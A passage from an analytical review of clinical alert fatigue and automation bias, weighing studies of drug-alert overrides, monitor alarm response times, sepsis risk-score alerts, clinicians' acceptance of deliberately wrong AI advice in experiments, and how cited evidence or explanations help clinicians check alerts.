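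Both failures are weaker evidence than they seem. Visits per year measure how much a clinician works for the organisation, not how rushed she is when an alert appears. A part-time doctor can still be rushed on the days she works, and the study had no data on time pressure or interruptions. The test of desensitisation used only six reminders, and the clinicians who received them were already seeing thousands of others, so they may have become used to reminders in general long before these six arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients for research.

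The positive findings also have a weakness, because cause and effect could run the other way. If a clinician ignores a reminder about an overdue test, the test stays overdue and the reminder may well return at the next visit. Clinicians who ignore reminders would then get more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if neither had made them less attentive.

Clinicians may also override a repeated alert because they have already made up their minds about it. When they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has considered a drug interaction and judged it safe has little reason to reconsider when the same warning appears at the next prescription. Her override could look like fatigue in the records, although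 she may have checked the warning properly the first time.

Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching as a possible explanation for their results, meaning that clinicians learn to respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right. Their findings on repeated alerts fit this explanation reasonably well if repeats are mostly uninformative. However, the study did not measure how often the alerts were right, so it could not test the explanation directly.

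### Slower responses at the bedside

Studies of bedside monitors show more clearly what staff do, because a camera can record how long a nurse takes to arrive. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Half the sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward. The monitors and other equipment produced 5,070 alarms.

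Reviewers watched the recordings and judged whether each alarm was valid and whether it was actionable. An alarm was valid if it correctly described the child's condition. It was actionable if it was valid and somebody intervened, consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were valid, but none was actionable. Of all alarms about a patient's condition, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable on the ward, compared with 76% and 13% in intensive care. Nurses can therefore learn to ignore an alarm that is usually accurate, because it hardly ever requires them to do anything.

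The researchers then timed responses to alarms that might signal a threat to life and that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The clock stopped when the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same child had set off in the previous two hours. Bonafide and colleagues report these times, in minutes:

| Unit and earlier non-actionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
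|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily, roughly doubling on the ward and tripling in intensive care. In the raw ward data, however, nurses who had faced 80 or more non-actionable alarms answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after a quiet two hours. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, so heavy exposure on the ward mostly lengthened the slowest responses. These figures come from only 58 alarms, and the differences between the middle and highest groups could be due to chance in both units.

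Any of the three explanations could account for the delay. A nurse who has found a loose sensor on each of four visits to the same child has good reason to expect another, so her delay would be a learned response. Or she may have stopped hearing the alarm, or be busy with another sick child. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill each patient was. They also filmed only during the day on weekdays and sought out patients with many alarms. Four of the nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras, so ordinary responses may be slower.

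The same group ran a larger video study on a medical unit of a children's hospital, with 38 nurses and 551 hours of recordings. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that less than 1% of alarms were actionable and that responses took more than 10 minutes on average. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times also depended on how long the nurse had been working, how many patients she had and how serious the child's condition was. Workload therefore seems to affect how quickly nurses respond, even though the annual totals in the New York study showed no effect.

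### What an override rate measures

Writers on alert fatigue often cite the figure that clinicians override 49–96% of drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues take it from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, so the underlying studies are at least 20 years old. The range covers results from different hospitals and kinds of alert, so its midpoint has no special meaning. It also includes only drug-safety warnings that appear during prescribing.

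Newer figures are similar. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In a hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million drug alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients there set off 323 alerts.

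It is tempting to treat such figures as a measure of fatigue, but an override may be the correct decision. Most of the studies in the review by Poly and colleagues asked pharmacists or doctors to judge whether overrides were appropriate, usually against the patient's chart and published guidelines. The results ranged from 29.4% to 100%. One of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients and shows the problem clearly:

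| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78.0% | 12% |

Doctors overrode the allergy alerts and the kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. An override rate of 78% could therefore result from a badly designed alert or from doctors ignoring good advice.

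Judging whether a dismissal was appropriate doesn't measure attention either. A doctor who dismissed all of those allergy alerts without reading them would be right most of the time. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to know whether she read and considered the alert, and they can't learn that from her click or from a later judgment of whether she was right to dismiss it.

Her stated reason may not tell them much either. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 24,849 interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already removed many false alerts, and clinicians overrode 60.2% of the rest, a fairly low rate by the standards of this field. To override one, a prescriber had to choose a reason from a list. The researchers took the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and examined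 eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. In 121 of those cases, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the charts showed that only 43 had done so. (Some monitoring may have taken place elsewhere and never reached the chart.)

The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as dangerous drops in blood pressure or abnormal heart rhythms. Reducing false alerts was evidently not enough to make these prescribers respond to serious alerts. But Slight and colleagues chose the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so about one in three is probably too high an estimate for prescribers in general.

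Judgements of whether an override was appropriate can also vary with the criteria. Nanji and colleagues studied interaction alerts over the same three years as Slight and colleagues and found the same override rate, 60.2%. But their reviewers considered only 12% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 68% in the study by Slight and colleagues. The two teams shared several members and may well have used the same alerts. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from different samples or standards rather than careless reviewing.

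The claim that nurses become less vigilant and override more alerts when they receive over 20 a shift should be set aside, because the study cited for it has no such result. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, attribute the finding to Slight and colleagues and say it came from British hospitals. The paper they cite is the American study of prescribing described above, which did not count alerts per shift.

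### How doctors describe it

Interviews can provide information missing from the logs. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors used commercial record systems with alerts about drugs, allergies, blood-clot prevention and resuscitation plans.

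The clinicians described three experiences with alerts. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and cancelled it without reading further, which one doctor compared to playing whack-a-mole. And sometimes they had to work hard to understand what an alert meant and what to do about it. Only this effort to understand alerts consistently felt tiring. Many thought cancelling alerts they recognised was efficient, and some said an alert they quickly overrode had still prompted a useful thought.

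This makes response time as ambiguous as the override rate. A doctor may dismiss an alert in two seconds because they recognised it correctly or because they ignored it, and may take thirty seconds because they are thinking carefully or because the wording confuses them. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring their clicks.

The interviews also support parts of all three explanations. Doctors complained about irrelevant alerts, repeats and several arriving at once, which agrees with the New York findings. They rarely blamed the total number of alerts by itself. But they also described fatigue in waves, during ward rounds, on night shifts covering several wards, or when tasks had piled up. An annual count of visits would miss those waves, as well as the pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages that compete with the alerts for a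 doctor's attention.

Some accounts sounded like desensitisation. One doctor said that people became careful again after a mistake, but that the brain "becomes complacent again" when nothing more went wrong. Another doubted that a new colour or typeface would help for long, because people stopped paying attention to an alert that had popped up 20 times in a day, whatever it looked like. Others described something closer to learning to respond less often because so many alerts were irrelevant. One doctor compared repeated irrelevant alerts to the boy who cried wolf, and a few had become suspicious of alerts in general. If such general suspicion is common, a hospital's poor drug alerts could reduce attention to a good sepsis alert.

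Doctors also learned from each other to ignore alerts. New arrivals watched colleagues click through them with obvious irritation and took this to be normal. Doctors paid less attention when an alert went to a whole team, reasoning that "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". That could be a problem for Stanford's design, which alerts both the nurse and the physician, although the instruction to hold a huddle gives them a shared task. Doctors welcomed alerts about discharge prescriptions, for which they felt personally and legally responsible, though they often disregarded them.

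Several doctors also quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. San Diego's sepsis alert appears at the same point.

Accounts from twenty volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and people cannot reliably report alerts they failed to notice. Newton and colleagues did not check the accounts against system logs.

### From drug alerts and alarms to risk scores

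There is less direct evidence about early-warning scores than about other alerts. The New York clinicians were responding to fixed rules, the Philadelphia team filmed bedside monitor alarms, and the Australian doctors had no AI-based alerts, as far as Newton and colleagues know. The direct evidence includes the complaints from Michigan nurses and the Pennsylvania clinician who pressed a button to clear the screen.

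Monitor alarms and risk-score alerts differ most in volume. A child outside intensive care can set off up to 152 monitor alarms a day, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*. In the earlier example of a 500-bed hospital, each nursing post received about one risk-score alert a day, so the response times from the video study can't be assumed to apply to risk-score alerts. The gap in volume may narrow as hospitals add sensors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of wearable monitors and lists alarm overload among the difficulties for nurses.

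Risk-score alerts differ from the alarms in the video study less in accuracy than in volume. In the four-system test of the newer Epic model, only 3% to 5% of alerts were correct within 12 hours. In the video study, 1% of ward alarms and 13% of intensive care alarms were actionable. If staff decide how often to respond based on how often alerts prove right, they have good reason to respond rarely to risk scores.

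Clinicians may learn how accurate sepsis alerts are less reliably than they do for monitor alarms. A nurse who goes to a monitor alarm can see at once whether a sensor has come loose. A sepsis alert is a forecast, and her shift may end before it proves right or wrong. If she dismissed it, she may never find out. Her impression of the alerts' accuracy would then depend on a few memorable patients and on what her colleagues say.

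The effect of repetition probably carries over best from drug alerts to early-warning AI, because risk scores also flag the same patient repeatedly. Suppose Mrs Adler's doctor dismisses Monday's alert because she had just been for a walk. If he behaves like the New York clinicians, he will probably dismiss Tuesday night's alert as well. Dismissing a repeated drug-interaction alert is often reasonable, because the drugs haven't changed. But Mrs Adler may have become ill since Monday, and the second alert may look exactly like the first.

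Responding to a risk score can also take more effort than responding to a drug alert. A drug alert interrupts a decision the doctor has nearly made, and she can accept it by changing the order. To respond properly to a risk score, she may have to leave what she is doing and examine a patient on another floor. Ignoring the score saves her more time, so a busy shift might reduce responses to risk scores more than responses to drug alerts, though none of these studies tested that.

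Even a moderate decline in response rate would change the advice from Chan and colleagues. If the assistant checks 60% of flagged patients, flagging 40 leads to 24 checks. If flagging 80 halves her response rate to 30%, it also leads to 24 checks, and those patients are at lower risk on average. In the New York clinics, two extra reminders per visit were associated with a fall of about that size. A hospital could look for the point where more alerts stop leading to more checks among its own staff by comparing how often they open the chart after an alert on days with few alerts and on days with many.

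## Why clinicians accept recommendations without checking

Mrs Adler's doctor could also make the opposite mistake and order antibiotics and a large volume of fluid because the screen recommended them, without opening her notes or going to her bed. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias, in which people rely on a system's output instead of looking for information themselves. There is good evidence for automation bias, but much weaker evidence that a high number of alerts makes it worse by leaving staff no time to check.

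### How an alert changes what people check

One experiment, reported in three papers, recorded what people looked up as well as what they decided. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, only one of which was dangerous for that patient.

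For three of the patients, the software flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. For the last three, the software was off, and the students knew this. From the alert or the prescribing screen, they could open a standard drug reference with enough information to identify every error. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

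| Software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine | Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | Share of task time on references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% | 47.1% | 34.0% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% | 44.2% | 18.2% |
| No alert for the danger, false alert for a safe medicine | 77.8% | 64.3% | 15.4% | 26.6% |

The last two columns come from *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), which analysed the log of reference use. It excluded scenarios with interruptions, and the time shares cover only scenarios in which a student opened at least one reference.

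Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. The students did much worse with incorrect software than with none, because they missed more dangers and accepted nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, leaving out medicines that the patients needed.

According to the log, students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of scenarios with the software off, but in 15.4% when it was on and raised no alert about that medicine. Most students seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe, instead of looking it up themselves.

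The students still did some checking. When the software flagged a safe medicine, they opened the reference for it 48.9% of the time, about as often as they did for a correctly flagged one. Few looked up medicines the software had not flagged. On a ward, an alert that highlights Mrs Adler's pulse might similarly lead her doctor to check the pulse and overlook her forearm.

Among students who did not open the reference for the falsely flagged medicine, 82.8% left the medicine out. So did 45.9% of those who opened it, although the page contradicted the alert. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that people have the information on screen but don't process it well enough to notice the conflict.

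Even with the software off, 35.4% of students who opened the reference for the dangerous medicine missed the danger, so the alerts do not explain every miss. Some students probably misread the page or did not know enough to use it. With incorrect software, the figure was 45.9%, but it comes from only 37 scenarios. The benefit of opening a reference is also uncertain, because the students who looked things up may have been more careful in other ways. Checking habits varied widely, with 34 students opening at least one reference in every scenario and 11 never opening any.

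Students spent the smallest share of their time on references when the alerts were correct, and they also made the fewest errors then. Correct alerts may have let students settle the question quickly, while false ones puzzled some students enough to make them read further. A hospital that measured only how long staff spent checking could therefore mistake efficient work for carelessness.

### Harder tasks and mental effort

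If people accept alerts unchecked because they have too much to do, they should have made this error more often in harder scenarios. Lyell and colleagues made some scenarios harder by listing eight medicines instead of three and adding more conditions, test results and other details. They interrupted other scenarios with a dose calculation.

| Scenario, with incorrect software | Accepted the false alert | Missed the dangerous medicine |
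|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.2% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 59.5% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 64.2% | 75.0% |

Neither complexity nor interruptions increased automation bias. The students accepted slightly fewer false alerts in the harder scenarios, though the differences could be due to chance.

Complexity did reduce checking. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. The median simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent roughly 55 and 63 seconds on references. These figures are approximate because the times cover all scenarios, while the shares cover only those in which students opened a reference. Total checking time was apparently about the same whether a scenario had three medicines or eight, so students spent about 18 seconds per medicine in simple scenarios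 and 8 in complex ones.

Less checking per medicine did not lead to more errors, which is puzzling. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two levels of complexity were too similar in difficulty, since students without the software missed nearly half of the dangers at both. They also suggest that the interruptions did little harm because half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had left off.

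The remaining paper from the experiment, published in 2018, measured cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera summarise it as finding that students who missed dangers had a lower load than those who caught them, while load did not differ between students who accepted false alerts and those who did not. The lower load is hard to reconcile with the idea that overloaded people fall back on the software, and fits better with the view that people avoid effortful thinking when an easier option is available. However, relying on the software could also be what lowered the load, because a student who assumes that an unflagged medicine is safe has less to think about.

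The experiment did not vary the number of alerts. Each student was due to receive only six, with no time limit, no other patients waiting, and no risk of harming anyone. Half of the alerts were correct, compared with about one in eight for the first Epic sepsis model. The students did not find out during the experiment which ones were wrong, so they had little chance to learn to distrust the alerts, as hospital staff can over months.

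The New York clinicians received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none of them, while the students saw a handful and accepted most of the false ones. This is evidence against a high volume of alerts causing unchecked acceptance, but it is weak because the two groups differ in many other ways.

### Compliance and reliance

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have a theory that predicts when staff will follow alerts. In work published in the early 2000s, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which is holding back when it gives none. Too much compliance leads to commission errors (acting on a false warning), and too much reliance leads to omission errors (missing a problem the system did not flag).

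According to the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in 2006 with people who flew simulated drones while an automated system monitored the aircraft for faults. False alarms made the participants less ready to respond to warnings, while misses led them to watch the instruments more closely. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses seemed to reduce only reliance.

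Applied to early-warning systems, the theory predicts that staff who receive mostly false alerts will respond to fewer of them. A rise in alerts should therefore lower the response rate when the extra alerts are mostly false, as they usually are after a hospital lowers its threshold. Alert numbers can also rise because more patients are ill, as happened in the pandemic. A larger share of alerts may then be correct, and the response rate could rise too.

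In theory, clinicians are more likely to accept recommendations without checking when a system is accurate. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so people are less likely to catch its occasional failures. If a hospital cuts false alerts, staff could therefore follow the remaining false ones more readily. The change is still likely to be worthwhile if the number of false alerts falls far enough.

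Misses may be harder for staff to learn from than false alarms, because no message appears when a model misses a patient and a nurse may never find out. The first Epic sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan, so nurses there should not have read anything into the absence of an alert. A nurse who ignores most alerts could plausibly still be reassured when a patient has none, although the drone experiments did not test people who rarely learned of the system's misses.

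### When doctors receive wrong advice

Experiments with qualified doctors give very different estimates of how often they accept wrong advice. In the most reassuring experiment, the doctors formed their own plan first. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the recommendations, four with safe doses and two with doses that were dangerously high or low.

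The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to give the treatment automatically, or 92% if those who asked for a senior colleague's opinion are included. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. After some of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried to change the doctors' minds but succeeded only 5% of the time.

Several features of the study made unsafe advice easier to reject. The doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the rejection rate. The doctors had no time limit, knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and had examined the patient before they saw any advice. The 19 doctors whose eyes were tracked fixated 37% more often on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but gave no extra attention to the chart or monitor. The doctors may have compared the advice with a plan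 they had already made, in which case they had done most of their checking before they saw it. On a ward, an early-warning alert often arrives before the doctor has formed a view.

Unsafe advice may still have had some influence on the doctors. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved from the original dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the gap between the two, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may therefore reject a recommendation and still move some way towards it.

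*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably built trust, and a wrong rating on a mammogram can look more plausible than a huge dose of fluid.

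Training clinicians to use AI does not seem to be enough to stop them from accepting its recommendations without checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted them.

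Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the three flawed cases averaged about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Some doctors in the flawed group may have done no worse than they would have alone. Lyell and colleagues could separate the two effects because their students also prescribed with the software off. The Pakistani trial also cannot show the effect of time pressure, because both groups had 12.5 minutes per case.

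A later trial of the same kind, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors may therefore accept some wrong advice because they don't know which advice to doubt. However, they could also have accepted the traffic light without checking it, which would have helped them whenever the light was right.

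Wrong advice can do harm even when a system helps on balance. In a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues, clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 invented cases, then saw advice that could be right or wrong and decided whether to change their answers. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the advice improved 13.1% of the decisions and turned 5.2% from right to wrong. Lyell and colleagues report that the clinicians were no more likely to accept wrong advice on difficult cases, and they found the same in their own study.

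### What time pressure adds

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied time pressure in an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate, and many of the rest had large errors. In each round, a countdown gave participants ten seconds per image for half of the images.

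Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They recorded automation bias when a participant was right without the AI but then switched to its wrong answer. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 under the countdown and 19 without it.

The countdown did make participants rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In the 38 cases of automation bias, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Overall, though, participants under the countdown were more accurate with the AI than alone, with an average error of 12.2 points compared with 15.3.

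With only 38 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure on how often people switched. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary inconsistency, because people vary considerably on this task and nobody repeated the estimates without the AI. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how likely a participant is to accept a wrong estimate.

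Earlier findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. They also point out that the pressure pathologists feel usually comes from having many cases, not from a countdown. A countdown limits the time for each decision but does not create a queue of cases or expose people to repeated false alerts.

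### What decides between acceptance and dismissal

A simple calculation shows why being short of time need not lead to acceptance. Suppose a clinician can accept an alert unread, dismiss it unread or check it properly. Accepting it does harm only if the alert is wrong, and dismissing it does harm only if the alert is right:

Expected cost of accepting unread = (1 − positive predictive value) × cost of a wrong acceptance

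Expected cost of dismissing unread = positive predictive value × cost of a wrong dismissal

Checking an alert is worthwhile as long as it does less harm, by taking time from other patients, than accepting or dismissing the alert unchecked would. On a busy shift that harm is greater, and at some point one of the two shortcuts becomes more attractive than checking. Whether clinicians are better off accepting or dismissing alerts then depends on how accurate the alerts are and how harmful it is to act on a false alert or miss a real one.

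For example, suppose 12% of alerts are correct, a wrong dismissal does 10 units of harm, and a wrong acceptance does 1. The expected harm is then 0.88 units for accepting an alert unread and 1.2 for dismissing it unread, so accepting is less harmful on average even though most alerts are false. If a wrong acceptance instead does 3 units of harm, perhaps because the patient has heart failure, as Mrs Adler does, the expected harm of accepting rises to 2.64 and dismissing becomes less harmful. These harm values are invented, and clinicians do not do such sums at the bedside. They may respond to the effort and blame they would face themselves as well as to the harm to the patient.

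A system can make either accepting or overriding an alert easier. In the system the students used, removing a medicine resolved the alert, while overriding it required a reason, so accepting was slightly easier. This may have contributed to the high acceptance of false alerts, though Lyell and colleagues did not test this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The task was not clinical, but the result supports the idea that people tend to leave a suggestion in place when changing it takes more effort.

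If a hospital makes alerts harder to dismiss, clinicians might therefore accept more of them without checking more of them. The effect may not be strong, because the prescribers in the Harvard-affiliated practices had to give a reason for every override and still overrode most interaction alerts. When accepting an alert means going to examine a patient, dismissing it takes less effort.

People also defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. This could apply to sepsis alerts, which even a bedside examination cannot fully confirm or rule out.

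Protocols could make acceptance the default. If a ward's rules require blood cultures and a lactate test after every sepsis alert, a nurse can follow them without reading the chart, but may have to justify dismissing an alert. US hospitals also have to report how often they meet a national sepsis treatment measure called SEP-1, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* discusses using AI to help them meet it. Such requirements probably encourage clinicians to act on alerts they haven't checked, but none of the experiments described here tested this. Ordering a test can also be a way of checking an alert, as it may have been for the Bern doctors.

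Fear of blame probably makes doctors more likely to accept alerts about conditions as serious as sepsis. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient dies, the warning is on record, whereas a later reviewer is less likely to trace harm from unnecessary antibiotics back to the alert. This is also an inference, and there is evidence against a strong effect, since the Australian doctors habitually disregarded discharge alerts despite feeling legally responsible.

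Staff may also feel less responsible because a system is involved. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* suggests that people may reduce their effort or shed responsibility when an automated system performs the same task. A nurse can pass an alert to a doctor without checking it, assuming that the doctor will, while the doctor assumes that the nurse already has, so both in effect accept the alert without examining the patient.

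### Does alert volume cause unchecked acceptance?

A high number of alerts probably reduces checking, but the evidence does not show that it makes clinicians accept the alerts they leave unchecked. Checking falls partly because a reviewer who has time for 12 checks cannot do 40. The students also spent less time per medicine when they had more medicines to prescribe, which is some further evidence that a higher volume reduces checking. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, notes that cognitive overload can promote default thinking over conscious analysis.

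Clinicians are likely to dismiss many early-warning alerts by default, because most of the alerts are false, compliance falls as false alarms increase, and responding properly takes more effort than pressing a button. The findings on the New York reminders and on bedside alarms are consistent with this.

Clinicians are more likely to accept a recommendation when the system is usually right, when acting on it takes one click, or when a protocol requires action. Under those conditions, more alerts could well lead to more unchecked acceptances, because staff would have less time to catch wrong alerts. The countdown experiment gives limited support for this. The pathologists gave more weight to a generally helpful system when they had less time, but they did not abandon correct answers more often.

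A proper test would vary the number of alerts and their accuracy separately, and record both what clinicians opened and what they did. None of these experiments did this. A hospital could learn something from its own logs if it recorded chart use as well as button presses. The San Diego nurses often answered sepsis alerts by saying that they would notify a doctor. If they chose that answer more often on days with many alerts, after opening less of the chart, that would suggest that a high volume of alerts leads nurses to accept them without checking. If they instead answered more often that they suspected no infection, also after opening less of the chart, that would suggest that high volume leads them to dismiss alerts.

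## Whether cited evidence and explanations help clinicians check

A hospital short of staff time can make alerts quicker to check by showing the evidence for each alert on the same screen. The doctor can then see which values raised a patient's score without searching the chart. This helps the doctor catch a wrong alert only if they read the display and it can reveal that kind of error.

### What each kind of evidence can reveal

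Software can support its output with contributing factors, a trend, a confidence value or a link from a sentence to its source in the chart. The times below are rough estimates and assume the alert is already open.

| Evidence | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors | A value from the wrong day; an irrelevant factor; a doctor's own blood-culture order counted as a sign of sepsis | A harmless cause for a true value; anything the model never received | Seconds to read, minutes to find out why a value is abnormal |
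| Trend | A brief spike; a typing error; a value that is normal for this patient | The cause of a real change | Seconds |
| Confidence value | None directly, though it suggests which outputs to check first | A mistake made with high confidence | A second or two, plus any check it prompts |
| Sentence linked to its source | An invented or distorted statement | A source that is wrong or out of date | About ten seconds a link, or longer if the whole note matters |

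A list of factors can accurately describe the model's calculation even when the model is wrong about the patient. The list can also be incomplete. TREWS selects its starred factors by replacing one value at a time. If a fast pulse and fast breathing are nearly interchangeable in a model, replacing either one may barely change the risk, so neither gets a star. Henry and colleagues also describe ranking values by the size of the change, so a value that lowered the risk could in principle get a star too.

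A trend would help more with Mrs Adler's pulse. If the readings were 84 at six in the morning, 86 at ten and 118 at two, her doctor would probably ask what had happened just before two. But a sudden infection could cause the same jump, and readings four hours apart can't show when it began.

A risk score is easy to mistake for a confidence value, which estimates how likely an output is to be correct. A score of 67 on the Epic index does not mean a 67% chance of deterioration, since only about one alert in five was correct at Stanford's threshold of 65.

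In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ClinTrace, software that gives each sentence of generated text a confidence score. As a language model writes each word, it assigns weights, called attention, to parts of its source text. ClinTrace adds up these weights for each source sentence. If the weight behind a generated sentence falls mainly on a few source sentences, ClinTrace cites them and gives a high "groundedness" score, but if the weight is spread across many, it gives a low score and flags the generated sentence for a clinician.

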